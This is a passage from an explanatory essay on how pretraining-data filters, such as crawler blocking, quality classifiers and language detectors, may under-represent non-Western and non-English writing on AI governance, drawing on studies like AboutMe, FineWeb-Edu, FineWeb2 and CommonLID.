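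Newer collections recover a lot of this material. FinePDFs, which Hugging Face released in 2025, holds about 3 trillion tokens from some 475 million PDFs in more than 1,700 languages. Hugging Face downloaded many truncated files again and used character recognition on those that needed it. English accounts for about 1.2 trillion tokens, Spanish for a little over 200 billion and Portuguese for just under 100 billion. The English share, around 40%, is close to its share of Common Crawl's web pages. Adding PDFs therefore does little to change the balance between English and other languages, but it brings in far more official and scholarly writing. A particular strategy that would otherwise be missing could be included in full.

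### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a text file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl honours these requests. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the sites it examined barred Common Crawl's crawler. More than 14% of news and politics sites barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 9% of education sites and 4% of shopping sites.

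If the refusals come mainly from Western newspapers, they should make training text less Western. Richard Fletcher's 2024 count for the Reuters Institute, *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, suggests that they do to some extent. At the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 20% in Mexico. But Poland was also at 20%, so the division isn't simply between the West and everyone else. These figures are also for OpenAI's crawler rather than Common Crawl's.

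*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports no discernible difference between regions in its latest crawl. That may mean only that sites showed the same robots.txt file to visitors from different regions, which wouldn't reveal whether Kenyan and American sites set different rules. Its main finding is that reputable news sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Refusals could therefore make the remaining journalism less reliable as well as less Western. If a newspaper opts out, a model might learn about an African data-protection dispute from a site that copied and distorted the newspaper's report.

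Ministries and policy institutes have less reason than newspapers to refuse AI crawlers, so their sites may be more like those of startups. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) checked 569 startups' sites in October 2026 and found that about 82% named no AI crawler in robots.txt. The comparison is rough, since startups also have a commercial interest in appearing in AI search results.

Crawler blocking matters more for this subject than for most because of its timing. Blocking a crawler in 2023 doesn't remove older pages from Common Crawl's archive, so models can still learn plenty from 2015 newspapers. But much of the journalism about AI laws dates from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and sites began blocking OpenAI's crawler in growing numbers after the company announced it in the summer of 2023. Western press coverage in the archive may therefore be thinner on AI governance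 than on older political subjects. Even so, this seems unlikely to outweigh Western writing's advantage in volume, links and language.

Some refusals have the opposite effect. Servers can block crawlers without listing the restriction in robots.txt, and a small ministry's firewall might block all automated visits, or all foreign ones, for security. Surveys based only on robots.txt would count such a site as open.

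### What a low count can prove

In C4, pages on American servers outnumber those on Nigerian servers by more than 3,000 to one. Google's researchers had already filtered the text with an English detector, some fixed rules and a list of banned words, so filters could have contributed to that ratio. But even if they had removed nine out of ten Nigerian pages and kept every American one, the ratio before filtering would still have been more than 300 to one. Most of the difference must come from something else, possibly the number of pages Nigerians had published, which pages the crawler collected or the habit of renting servers abroad.

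The same is probably true of national imbalances in governance writing, at least in text from before 2023, when far fewer countries outside the West had published strategies. The case is weaker for more recent text. Global South governments have been writing much more, and a lost PDF or an uncrawled site can't explain why a page that reached the pipeline was later dropped. Nobody has followed a set of governance pages through all these stages, so any percentage would be a guess.

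A finished dataset with only a dozen pages about Ubuntu and AI policy is weak evidence that its filters removed many, because the original pool might have held 15 such pages or 1,500. Researchers need to count these pages both before and after filtering, and only then can they try to estimate how much each stage contributed to the whole gap. Dodge and colleagues' count by country covers only the pages left after filtering.

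## English-language pages from outside the West

Researchers have done some of this before-and-after counting for English pages. They rebuilt several filters, ran them on text of known origin, and compared what each filter kept with what it removed. This evidence is especially relevant to the Nairobi policy institute, which publishes mainly in English. But the texts came from school newspapers and ordinary websites, and nobody analyzed the pages about AI governance separately.

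### How older quality classifiers work

Older quality classifiers learn to distinguish text that the developer considers good from a random sample of the web. To copy GPT-3's classifier, Gururangan and colleagues used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books and an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages as the good text, and 240 million words from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot as the web sample. The classifier learns a weight for each word and two-word phrase, positive if it is a sign of the good text and negative if it is a sign of ordinary web text. To score a new page, it adds up the weights and converts the total into an estimated probability that the page came from the good collection. The copy classified about 92% of new documents correctly.

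The classifier has no information about whether a page is true or where its author lives, so a Kenyan article can score lower than a British one only because of its wording. For example, the Kenyan article might name ministries, towns and newspapers that rarely appear in Wikipedia or in books by British and American authors.

OpenAI didn't set a fixed threshold for GPT-3. It kept pages at random, with a probability that rose steeply with the score. The rule in its 2020 paper on the model works out as

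probability of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

A page that scored 0.9 therefore had a 42% chance of being kept, one that scored 0.5 had about a 3% chance, and one that scored 0 had a 0.2% chance. This let a few unusual pages through, but fairly small differences in score could greatly change a page's chance of being kept.

### A test on school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the filter on 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Students wrote all the articles for similar audiences, which made it easier to isolate the effect of place. For 968 of the schools, the researchers compared the average score with census and school data.

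Each advantage had a modest effect with the others held constant. The average score was about one point out of 100 higher where the urban share of the county's population was 14 percentage points higher, the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or local homes cost twice as much. Together, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Modest effects can add up, though. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county and another is in a county that is 60% rural. In the urban school's area, the share of graduates is 30 percentage points higher and homes cost four times as much. The estimates imply that the urban school's articles would score about 0.08 higher. If they scored 0.28 and the rural school's scored 0.20, GPT-3's rule would keep about three urban articles for every two rural ones.

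Subject made a much larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points. An essay on AI law is usually long and political, so it would probably have a large advantage wherever its author lived.

The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The classifier's scores were only weakly related to the examiner's grades and depended much more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, which tends to prompt personal stories. Imperfect English may therefore lower a text's score less than a personal style does. But every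 essay came from a learner, so the results can't show how learners' scores compare with those of native speakers.

Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the classifier's scores for 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. A careful report on an African data-protection dispute would score no higher than a distorted version in similar prose.

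### How a language model's ratings become a filter

Newer classifiers replace the collection of good examples with ratings from a large language model, as when Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3's ratings to make FineWeb-Edu. Llama followed a scoring guide under which a page collects up to five points:

| Point | What the page needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
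| 2 | Material that bears on education, though perhaps superficial or badly organised |
| 3 | Coherent text that introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula |
| 4 | Substantial teaching material at grade-school level, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Outstanding, easy-to-follow teaching material with nothing too complex |

Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model on 410,000 of Llama's ratings and checked it against another 50,000. The small model turns a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses a simple formula to convert the list into a predicted rating. The program rounds this rating to a whole number, so with a threshold of 3 it keeps a page with a predicted rating of 2.6 but drops one with 2.4. With Llama's ratings treated as correct, the model had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that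 penalizes both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) report in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, a study of such classifiers, that the embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens. That is less than 400 words, so the opening of a long policy paper probably determines its rating. If the Nairobi institute's paper begins with acknowledgements and a minister's foreword, the classifier may never process the argument.

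The third point is the hardest for governance writing to earn. An article that explains what an algorithm is and how Kenyan law protects personal data might fit a school curriculum. An open letter urging parliament to reject a foreign company's data centre probably wouldn't, however good its reasons. The same would be true of an open letter in Brussels. A page's origin could still matter if Llama scores curriculum fit by mostly American standards. An essay linking AI to the US Constitution might then earn the point more easily than one linking it to Ubuntu philosophy. This is speculation, because Penedo and colleagues' bias checks didn't compare countries.

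### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

The most direct evidence of how filters treat writing from different places comes from AboutMe, a dataset that Lucy and colleagues built from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and took one other page at random from each site. They ran ten filters on the random pages and used the "about" pages to work out whose writing each filter removed.

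The researchers inferred where each site came from using its "about" page. A program found place names on the page and used context to identify them, so it should match "Alexandria, Virginia" to the United States, for example, and not to Egypt. The researchers then assigned the site to the country the page mentioned most often. This gave a country for 63% of sites, compared with about 10% using country endings in web addresses, such as ".uk".

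In a hand check of 200 pages, 91% of the country labels were accurate, but only in the sense that the page mentioned the country. The site's owners came from the country or worked there in about 79% of cases. A London charity that describes its projects in Kenya could be labelled Kenyan, and such errors would tend to make regions look more alike than they are.

Five of the ten filters judge a page's quality by how closely it resembles a chosen collection. One copies GPT-3's classifier. Three others use the same method, but each takes its good examples from a single source, either pages linked from Reddit, pages cited by Wikipedia, or Wikipedia itself. The fifth measures how well a simple statistical model of Wikipedia's wording predicts the page. The other five filters are four language detectors (fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect) and the Gopher rules, a set of fixed tests on length, repetition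 and symbols from a 2021 Google DeepMind model.

The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 30% from South Asian ones, compared with 26% for both Northern Europe and North America. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America fell in between. East Asian pages were therefore kept at about 0.93 times the rate of Northern European ones (0.69/0.74). Removal rates varied much more by subject, from 19% for law sites to 47% for women's fashion sites.

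Developers use different thresholds for the other nine filters, so Lucy and colleagues tested each one by removing roughly its lowest-scoring tenth of pages. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, but it removed only about 5% of pages overall because so many had the same score. If CLD2 dropped 4% of North European pages, it would drop about 10% of East Asian ones, and the retention ratio of East Asian to North European pages would be 0.94. Losses compound across successive filters. If the Gopher rules then reduced that ratio by another 7%, it would fall to about 0.87.

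Part of East Asia's disadvantage comes from what its English sites are about. About 29% of them belong to a group characterised by the words "quality" and "equipment", which is probably mostly manufacturers' catalogues. To separate the effect of region from that of subject, the researchers ran a regression for each of the nine scores. Each regression controlled for the site's subject, the page's length, whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, and whether it came from one of five mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand).

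The comparison below combines their estimates, using an otherwise similar African site as the baseline. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores are spread.

| Filter | American site | British site | Asian site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: copy of GPT-3's classifier | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Quality: likeness to Reddit-linked pages | +0.03 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
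| Quality: likeness to pages Wikipedia cites | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Quality: likeness to Wikipedia | −0.14 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Quality: predictability from Wikipedia's wording | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| English: fastText | +0.03 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| English: CLD2 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| English: CLD3 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| English: langdetect | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.07 |

These results don't fit the idea that quality classifiers systematically give lower scores to non-Western English. On three of the five quality measures, African sites scored slightly higher than comparable American or British ones. The regional differences are also much smaller than the differences between subjects. On the copy of GPT-3's classifier, news sites scored about a standard deviation higher than the sites of cleaning and repair firms.

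Asian sites had the lowest scores on all four language detectors, even with subject held constant, while African sites scored close to American ones. If the same held for governance writing, language detection would be more likely to remove an English article from Jakarta than one from Nairobi.

National wealth didn't explain the pattern. Lucy and colleagues found weak correlations between a country's GDP and its average score on three filters, but no significant relationship remained when they excluded China, which has a very large economy and was often the most heavily filtered country. They also found that quality scores were slightly lower for pages by people in jobs that survey respondents rated as less prestigious.

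A small difference in average scores can matter more if a filter is strict. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and Asian pages score 0.1 standard deviations lower on average than African ones. A filter that removed the lowest-scoring tenth of African pages would keep 90% of them and 88% of Asian pages, so the Asian rate would be 0.98 times the African one. A filter that kept only the top tenth of African pages would keep about 8.4% of Asian pages, or 0.84 times the African rate. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, so even a slight regional bias in its classifier could have a noticeable effect. The AboutMe study predates that classifier and can't show whether it has such a bias.

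The sample may also miss some of the worst losses. It includes only pages that fastText had given an English score above 0.5, so it leaves out English pages that the detector badly misclassified. It also excludes community groups that publish on Facebook or on sites with no "about" page.

### Why English pages fail an English test

Language detectors usually give one result for a whole page. Lucy and colleagues ran them on separate paragraphs and found that regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs labelled as another language. They looked at those paragraphs and found two explanations.

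Some of the paragraphs were in English but contained many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. A language detector relies on patterns of words and letters, and a list of Indonesian officials has few that are typical of English. This could easily affect governance writing. For example, the record of a public hearing on AI in Jakarta might list forty speakers with their ministries and home towns before reporting what they said.

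Other pages did contain more than one language. Some repeated their content in translation, and others switched between languages as bilingual people do in speech. The second language reflected the region, for example Chinese in East Asia, Spanish in Latin America and Polish in Eastern Europe.

Whether a bilingual page is kept depends heavily on the developer. Nearly a tenth of the AboutMe pages scored below 0.68 on fastText, so FineWeb's threshold of 0.65 would have removed most of that group. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an English dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia with a fastText threshold of only 0.3, although pages also had to pass CLD2. C4 used langdetect with a threshold of 0.99. A half-English, half-Chinese statement might pass the fastText test for Nvidia's dataset but fail the tests for FineWeb and C4.

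Developers could avoid much of this loss by running the detector on each paragraph and keeping the English ones. That would preserve the English half of a bilingual statement but could still delete the list of speakers at the Jakarta hearing.

### Where governance writing probably falls

Quality scores vary greatly with a page's subject, so how filters treat governance writing depends largely on what a classifier groups it with. The closest evidence is how the filters treated law, research and news.

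Several older filters favoured pages from news, research and law sites. Lucy and colleagues tested which pages would remain if developers kept only the tenth that each filter scored highest. A copy of GPT-3's classifier kept 27% of pages from news and media sites and 22% from research and university sites. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia kept 26% of research pages and 18% of law pages. If governance writing resembles these groups, the older filters probably made it a larger share of the training text than it was of the crawl.

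The resemblance may be loose, though. Lucy and colleagues' program grouped websites by the words on their "about" pages, and the most typical words for the law group were "law", "legal" and "firm". Many sites in that group probably belong to solicitors and injury lawyers, so they are weak evidence of how a filter would treat an analysis of Brazil's AI bill. Among research sites, CLD2 removed 8% of pages, compared with 5% overall, possibly because international research involves many foreign names and bilingual pages.

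FineWeb-Edu gives mixed evidence, because its classifier favours pages on history and politics but not those on business and law. Penedo and colleagues also compared how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted other kinds of writing, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The FineWeb-Edu model had a perplexity of 10.2 on a collection of academic papers, compared with 12.2 for the FineWeb model. It also did better on Wikipedia articles about regional history, but it did worse on ordinary web pages, with 18.3 compared with 14.5.

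FineWeb-Edu's classifier probably favors scholarly and explanatory writing about AI governance over ministry announcements, law-firm updates and opinion columns. If so, the effect on non-Western views depends on where people publish them. An African argument about data sovereignty might be kept if it appears in an open-access journal but filtered out if it appears in a newspaper column or a union's statement. A British union's statement might be filtered out too, but the British position is more likely to survive elsewhere, in journals, textbooks and encyclopedias.

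### Style, testimony and polemic

A page's style can affect whether a filter keeps it, even when its content stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the original information and change only the presentation. They then ran three classifiers of the newer type, FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia, on both versions.

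All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of pages went from a rating of 2 or less to at least 3, enough to enter the dataset. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results show that figure for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Even 6% is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text, although the 6% is a share of pages and the 9% a share of tokens. Rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average in all 26 subject areas the researchers used to sort the pages.

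The rewriting may have changed more than the style, because a language model asked to produce an encyclopedia article also tends to remove advertisements, fix broken sentences and organize the points, which could make a page more educational by anyone's standards. To check the ratings, the researchers had master's students use FineWeb-Edu's guide to score 100 of the documents whose scores had changed most. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that part of the problem is in the ratings used to train the classifiers. But these documents were extreme cases, so the gap for typical pages might be smaller.

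The experiment didn't compare regions, but if an encyclopedic style helps pages from every region, authors whose institutions teach and reward that style will benefit most. That would favor a Kenyan law professor, who probably writes that way already, over a village elder whose speech to a public meeting was transcribed and posted online.

Older classifiers seem to have a similar bias. The penalty for first- and second-person pronouns in the school newspapers was about five points, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prizewinning nonfiction. Newer filters may have made the problem worse for informal writing. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 247 for the FineWeb model to 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model on tweets in African American English. On tweets in a style associated with white Americans, it rose from 99 to 192, a somewhat smaller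 proportional increase.

However, personal writing did better in the AboutMe study than these results suggest. The Gopher rules removed 26% of pages from individuals' sites and 28% from organisations' sites, and every score-based filter rated individuals' pages higher on average. Most filters still did so when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on the same subject. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer of the common words the Gopher rules check for. Local community sites were also more likely than average to be in the top-scoring tenth on three quality filters. A long, fluent blog post by a Kenyan data worker may therefore do better than a Kenyan company's page of slogans, even if it does worse than a journal article.

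Nait Saada and colleagues help explain why a filter might still remove pages with a distinctive voice. Their formula gives a page a higher score if it is likely in the good collection and unlikely on the wider web. Suppose that angry first-person essays make up one in 10,000 documents in the good collection and one in 1,000 on the web. An ideal classifier would give them a score of 1/11, or about 0.09, because they are ten times as common on the web. A closely reasoned polemic against foreign AI companies could get a low score because it resembles thousands of rants about minor grievances.

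Adding a few such polemics to the good collection might not help much. Nait Saada and colleagues split one good collection into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, models trained on the filtered text got better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part, which was the most like ordinary web text. So the filter could screen out text of the same type as some documents the developers had chosen as good.

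Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using these classifiers to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset. This is encouraging for unusual writing, because a filter that removes only spam and broken pages can leave most polemics and testimony in place. But stricter filtering generally raised benchmark scores, which gives developers who choose filters by those scores a reason to remove more.

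### When classifiers disagree

Classifiers often disagree about which pages are high quality, so a page that one developer's classifier rejects may still reach another developer's model. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with one from DCLM, another open dataset project. DCLM's classifier was trained on instructions paired with answers and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In one snapshot, at least one of the two classifiers rated 11.4 million pages as high quality. Both chose 10.1% of those pages, while FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4% and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

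A governance page that fails one classifier may therefore pass another. An African activist's plain-language answer to "Who owns our data?" has little in common with a textbook chapter, but it might look like a good Reddit explanation. Still, a page that resembles neither a school lesson nor a popular Reddit answer could fail both classifiers, and Reddit's users are disproportionately American.

Developers can also combine classifiers. Su and colleagues ranked pages with three of them, DCLM's and two of their own, and gave each page the highest of its three ranks. This raised the share of text they counted as high quality to 25%, from between 9% and 14% with any one classifier. Models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average across ten tests, so using a broader definition of quality didn't make them less capable by that measure.

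They also found that conventional rules and a Wikipedia-based filter had been removing 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When they stopped applying those filters to high-rated pages, their model scored two points higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, than when they dropped the filters altogether. This change could help keep a policy brief full of headings and bullet points in the training data, but only if a classifier first rates it highly.

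Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite the lowest-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia rather than discarding them, turning about 400 billion tokens into 336 billion. This reduced errors and repetition, and models trained on the rewritten text did better on average than models trained on the originals. But the researchers didn't check whether the rewritten pages were faithful to the originals, and they acknowledged that rewriting might make the content less diverse.

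For governance writing, that risk includes softened criticism as well as factual mistakes. Suppose a Kenyan data worker writes, "They pay us two dollars an hour to watch murders, and then they call it innovation." A rewritten version might say that some workers have raised concerns about pay and exposure to distressing material. The accusation would be gone, but the page would still be in the training text, and an audit that counted web addresses would record it as kept.

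## Pages in other languages

If the Nairobi policy institute publishes its case for a Kenyan AI law only in Swahili, the text can reach a model only through a dataset that covers languages other than English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built one, FineWeb2, with 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. They started with the pages that had failed FineWeb's English test, about 60% of everything they had extracted from Common Crawl.

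Some bilingual pages that fail FineWeb's language test can still enter FineWeb2, but not all of them. FineWeb2 uses a different detector, which might label a half-Swahili page English even though FineWeb's test rejected it. FineWeb2 contains no English, so the page would probably end up in neither dataset.

### How a detector scores a page

FineWeb's detector uses fastText, a text-classification program from Facebook, and recognises 176 languages. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which has the same basic design but about 1,880 language labels.

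These detectors have no dictionary or grammar. They break a page into words and short runs of letters. With runs of three and a mark at each end of the word, the Swahili word *sera* ("policy") becomes "<se", "ser", "era" and "ra>". In training, the program learns a list of numbers for each fragment. To score a new page, it averages the lists for all the page's fragments and uses the average to calculate a raw score for each language. It then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

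share for a language = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all languages

A single word is weak evidence of a page's language, since *sera* is also Italian for "evening". A page of ordinary prose has thousands of fragments, and the misleading ones usually have little effect on the average. The language of footnotes, lists of names and short summaries is harder to identify.

Because the shares add up to 1, similar languages that both fit a page will each get a lower share. Suppose a detector has separate labels for standard Swahili and Congo Swahili, and gives a page raw scores of 5 for standard Swahili, 4.5 for Congo Swahili and 2 for English. The shares are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The page is almost certainly in some kind of Swahili, but its top share is only 0.60. It would pass the threshold of 0.5 used for every language in the CC-100 dataset, but fail the 0.7 that Google used for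 its multilingual dataset mC4.

### How pages get lost

A filter can drop a page because the language detector has no label for its language, mislabels it as a related language, or gives it too low a score.

FineWeb's language detector has no label for many African languages. *AfroScope* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) collects labelled text in 640 African languages, several times the total number of languages the detector recognises. A page in an unsupported language is either mislabelled as a supported one or dropped from the dataset.

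Detectors often confuse related languages, even when they have a label for each. Kwon and colleagues found that detectors often took Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, for Kirundi, its close relative in Burundi. If a developer trains on both languages, a Rwandan article on AI policy can still reach the model under the wrong label. Mislabelling does more damage when the label is for a distant language. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, says that leading detectors frequently label African-language text as English or French, though it was promoting a rival detector at the time. A Wolof article labelled as French would go through rules tuned for French, including a test for common French words, and could easily fail them.

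Thresholds remove the most pages. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text selected with different thresholds and found that the best setting varied by language. It was above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages GlotLID had labelled Swahili.

Two-thirds of the pages labeled Swahili were removed, but many of those probably weren't in Swahili. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 100,000 are in Swahili. A detector finds 95% of these and wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the other pages as Swahili. It will label 95,000 pages correctly and about a million wrongly, so less than 9% of its "Swahili" collection will be in Swahili. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in practice. For many smaller languages, detectors that scored well on test sentences produced web collections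 that were only about 5% accurate.

Developers of datasets for small languages have to discard a lot of pages, including some that really are in the target language. Pages with low scores are at risk, such as a Swahili commentary full of English technical terms and the names of foreign companies.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a formula:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

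The formula uses the median and standard deviation of the scores of all pages labeled as that language. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. If they are 0.45 and 0.30, subtracting gives 0.15, which the formula raises to 0.3. The threshold is therefore lower for languages that are harder for the detector to identify.

They also made lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. For those languages, they removed the documents without listed words unless the web address suggested the right language, for example through a country ending. That exception could keep a government page with unusual vocabulary in the dataset.

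*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing text line by line instead of by page. This could recover a Swahili summary from an English page, although a single line gives the detector much less text to analyze.

### Tests on real web pages

Until recently, researchers mostly tested language detectors on clean text such as encyclopedia articles and Bible translations. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built a harder test, CommonLID, from 373,230 lines of web text labelled by speakers of the languages. They ran eight detectors on it and on five other test sets.

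The scores below are for three of the eight detectors. They are F1 scores, averaged over the languages that each detector supports.

| Test text | GlotLID | Meta's fastText detector | Google's CLD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated encyclopedia-style text | 96.5 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Bibles | 93.0 | 43.8 | 73.8 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 84.4 | 68.2 | 81.7 |
| Social media | 85.8 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
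| CommonLID web text | 68.6 | 72.6 | 79.3 |

GlotLID scores 96.5 on clean text but 68.6 on web text, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated accuracy for many languages. The comparison is rough because each test set covers different languages. For example, the Bible test covers 927 of GlotLID's languages, while the web test covers 96.

Some of the fall also comes from the labels. CommonLID has one label for Swahili in general and another for coastal Swahili, and similar pairs for Arabic, Chinese and Malay. A detector with only one label of a pair is marked wrong on every line with the other label, although a developer collecting Swahili would lose no text. Pleias, a French AI company, reports in the documentation for *CommonLingua*, its rival detector from 2026, that GlotLID's accuracy on CommonLID rises from 58% to 71% when equivalent labels count as the same.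 Pleias has an interest in the comparison, and reports 83% for its own detector. Even 71% is far below the scores on clean text.

The human labels contain mistakes too. Pleias left Lingala out of its test because most of the samples were in other, closely related languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list among GlotLID's errors a headline about China's suppression of Uyghur religious freedom, which GlotLID labels as Uyghur and CommonLID as Uzbek. The headline appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters, so GlotLID was probably right.

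Other errors are real and look more worrying for policy documents. GlotLID labelled a Chinese footnote citing a research report as Hebrew, and a French line about investment advice as Dutch. A detector that scores whole pages would usually still identify the right language despite a few such lines, but one that works line by line could remove a report's references.

For African languages, the results depend heavily on how researchers run the test:

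| Test | GlotLID | AfroLID |
|---|---|---|
| African languages, six test sets combined (Ortiz Suarez and colleagues) | 88.7 | 71.8 |
| African languages in CommonLID (Kwon and colleagues) | 94.3 | 90.5 |
| CommonLID, all supported languages (Ortiz Suarez and colleagues) | 68.6 | 43.5 |

AfroLID, a detector made for African languages, scores 90.5 in one test on CommonLID and 43.5 in another, probably because Kwon and colleagues, who report the higher score, used only the African part of the dataset. In the full test, AfroLID also had to label lines in Russian, Vietnamese and dozens of other languages it doesn't cover, and each line it mislabelled as an African language lowered its score. The full test is closer to what happens in a crawl. GlotLID's 94.3 may be a little high, because about 7% of the African test sentences overlapped with its training data.

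The published CommonLID scores are averages, which can hide large differences between languages. Burchell (2026), in *CommonLID Update*, announced an online leaderboard that compares detectors language by language. These comparisons will be much more reliable for some languages than others, since CommonLID has 16,455 lines of Hausa, 3,666 of Hindi, 3,118 of Thai and 1,617 of Amharic, but only four of Zulu. Kwon and colleagues report scores on individual languages for one of their own detectors, including 94.2 for Congo Swahili, 95.3 for Kirundi and 96.1 for Moroccan Arabic. Their test set came from the same sources as the training data, so the detector would probably score lower on web pages.

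Large language models aren't yet a substitute for dedicated language-identification tools such as GlotLID. On Kwon and colleagues' test of 640 African languages, the best of three large language models scored 47, compared with 69 for GlotLID. Running such a model on billions of pages would also cost far more.

### Learning a language from the Bible

For many languages, religious texts are the only clean text available in large amounts. Kwon and colleagues calculate that religious texts, mostly Bible translations, make up 73% of the African-language sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of those in AfroLID's.

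A detector trained this way might fail to recognize the language of policy writing. Its training text would contain fragments of the words for "lord", "sin" and "harvest" thousands of times, but rarely or never fragments of the words for "data protection" or "algorithm". Articles on AI also borrow terms from English or French, and each borrowed word raises the wrong language's score. This is an inference from how detectors work, because nobody has tested them on AI policy writing in these languages.

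Kwon and colleagues found that detectors generally did well on government text and news, which suggests that official prose itself isn't a problem. They did worse on web text and on human-rights text, where several languages scored close to zero. GlotLID averaged 74 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 117 African languages. The declaration resembles governance writing more than the Bible does, but the average also includes languages that GlotLID doesn't support. The risk is probably small for Swahili and Hausa, which have plenty of news text, and larger for languages that a detector was trained to recognize only from scripture.

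FineWeb2's contents are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. In 70% of its 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to both the shortage of other writing online and the detector's narrow training data. If most of a language's web pages are scripture, a better detector would find little governance writing to add.

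### Creole pages in the discard pile

Penedo and colleagues also released the pages that FineWeb2's filters had removed, so other researchers could search them. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) looked for French-based Creole languages, which about 15 million people speak. These languages share much of their vocabulary with French but have different grammar.

They used a list of distinctive words for each Creole and kept any page with at least five different words from its list. A second list helped remove spam. In a trial on Wikipedia articles, the five-word test found 158 of 200 articles in French Guianese Creole and wrongly selected four of 9,800 in French.

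They then applied the word lists both to the pages FineWeb2 had kept and to those it had removed:

| Language | Kept pages that passed | Removed pages that passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 222,800 | 351,000 | 573,800 |
| Mauritian Creole | 7,800 | 6,900 | 14,600 |
| Réunion Creole | 7,400 | 3,500 | 10,900 |
| Lesser Antillean Creole | 900 | 7,400 | 8,300 |
| Seychellois Creole | 3,100 | 2,500 | 5,600 |

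The recovered pages nearly doubled the usable Mauritian collection. Dent and colleagues say the Haitian collection also nearly doubled, but by their figures it grew to more than two and a half times its original size.

The removed pages already carried the right language label, so they were lost after language detection. Dent and colleagues don't identify which later rule removed them. They read samples and judged most of the recovered pages to be in the right language or a closely related Creole. In the Seychellois material they found many parliamentary reports, which could include debates on AI. They didn't count pages by subject, though, and much of the Mauritian text came from one prolific language activist.

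Most of what FineWeb2 removed seems to have been junk. Only about 8% of the discarded Haitian pages and 1% of the discarded Mauritian ones passed the word-list test. But of the 20,400 Mauritian pages that FineWeb2 kept, only 38% passed, and most of the rest appeared to be repetitive text, much of it from commercial sites. In Mauritian Creole, the filters removed some real pages and kept a larger number of bad ones.

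### Rules that assume English

Many rule-based filters were first written for English, and some make no sense in other scripts. The Gopher rules require at least two words from a short list that includes "the", "of" and "and", and an average word length between three and ten characters. Penedo and colleagues used English text to tune FineWeb's tests for end punctuation and for lines under 30 characters.

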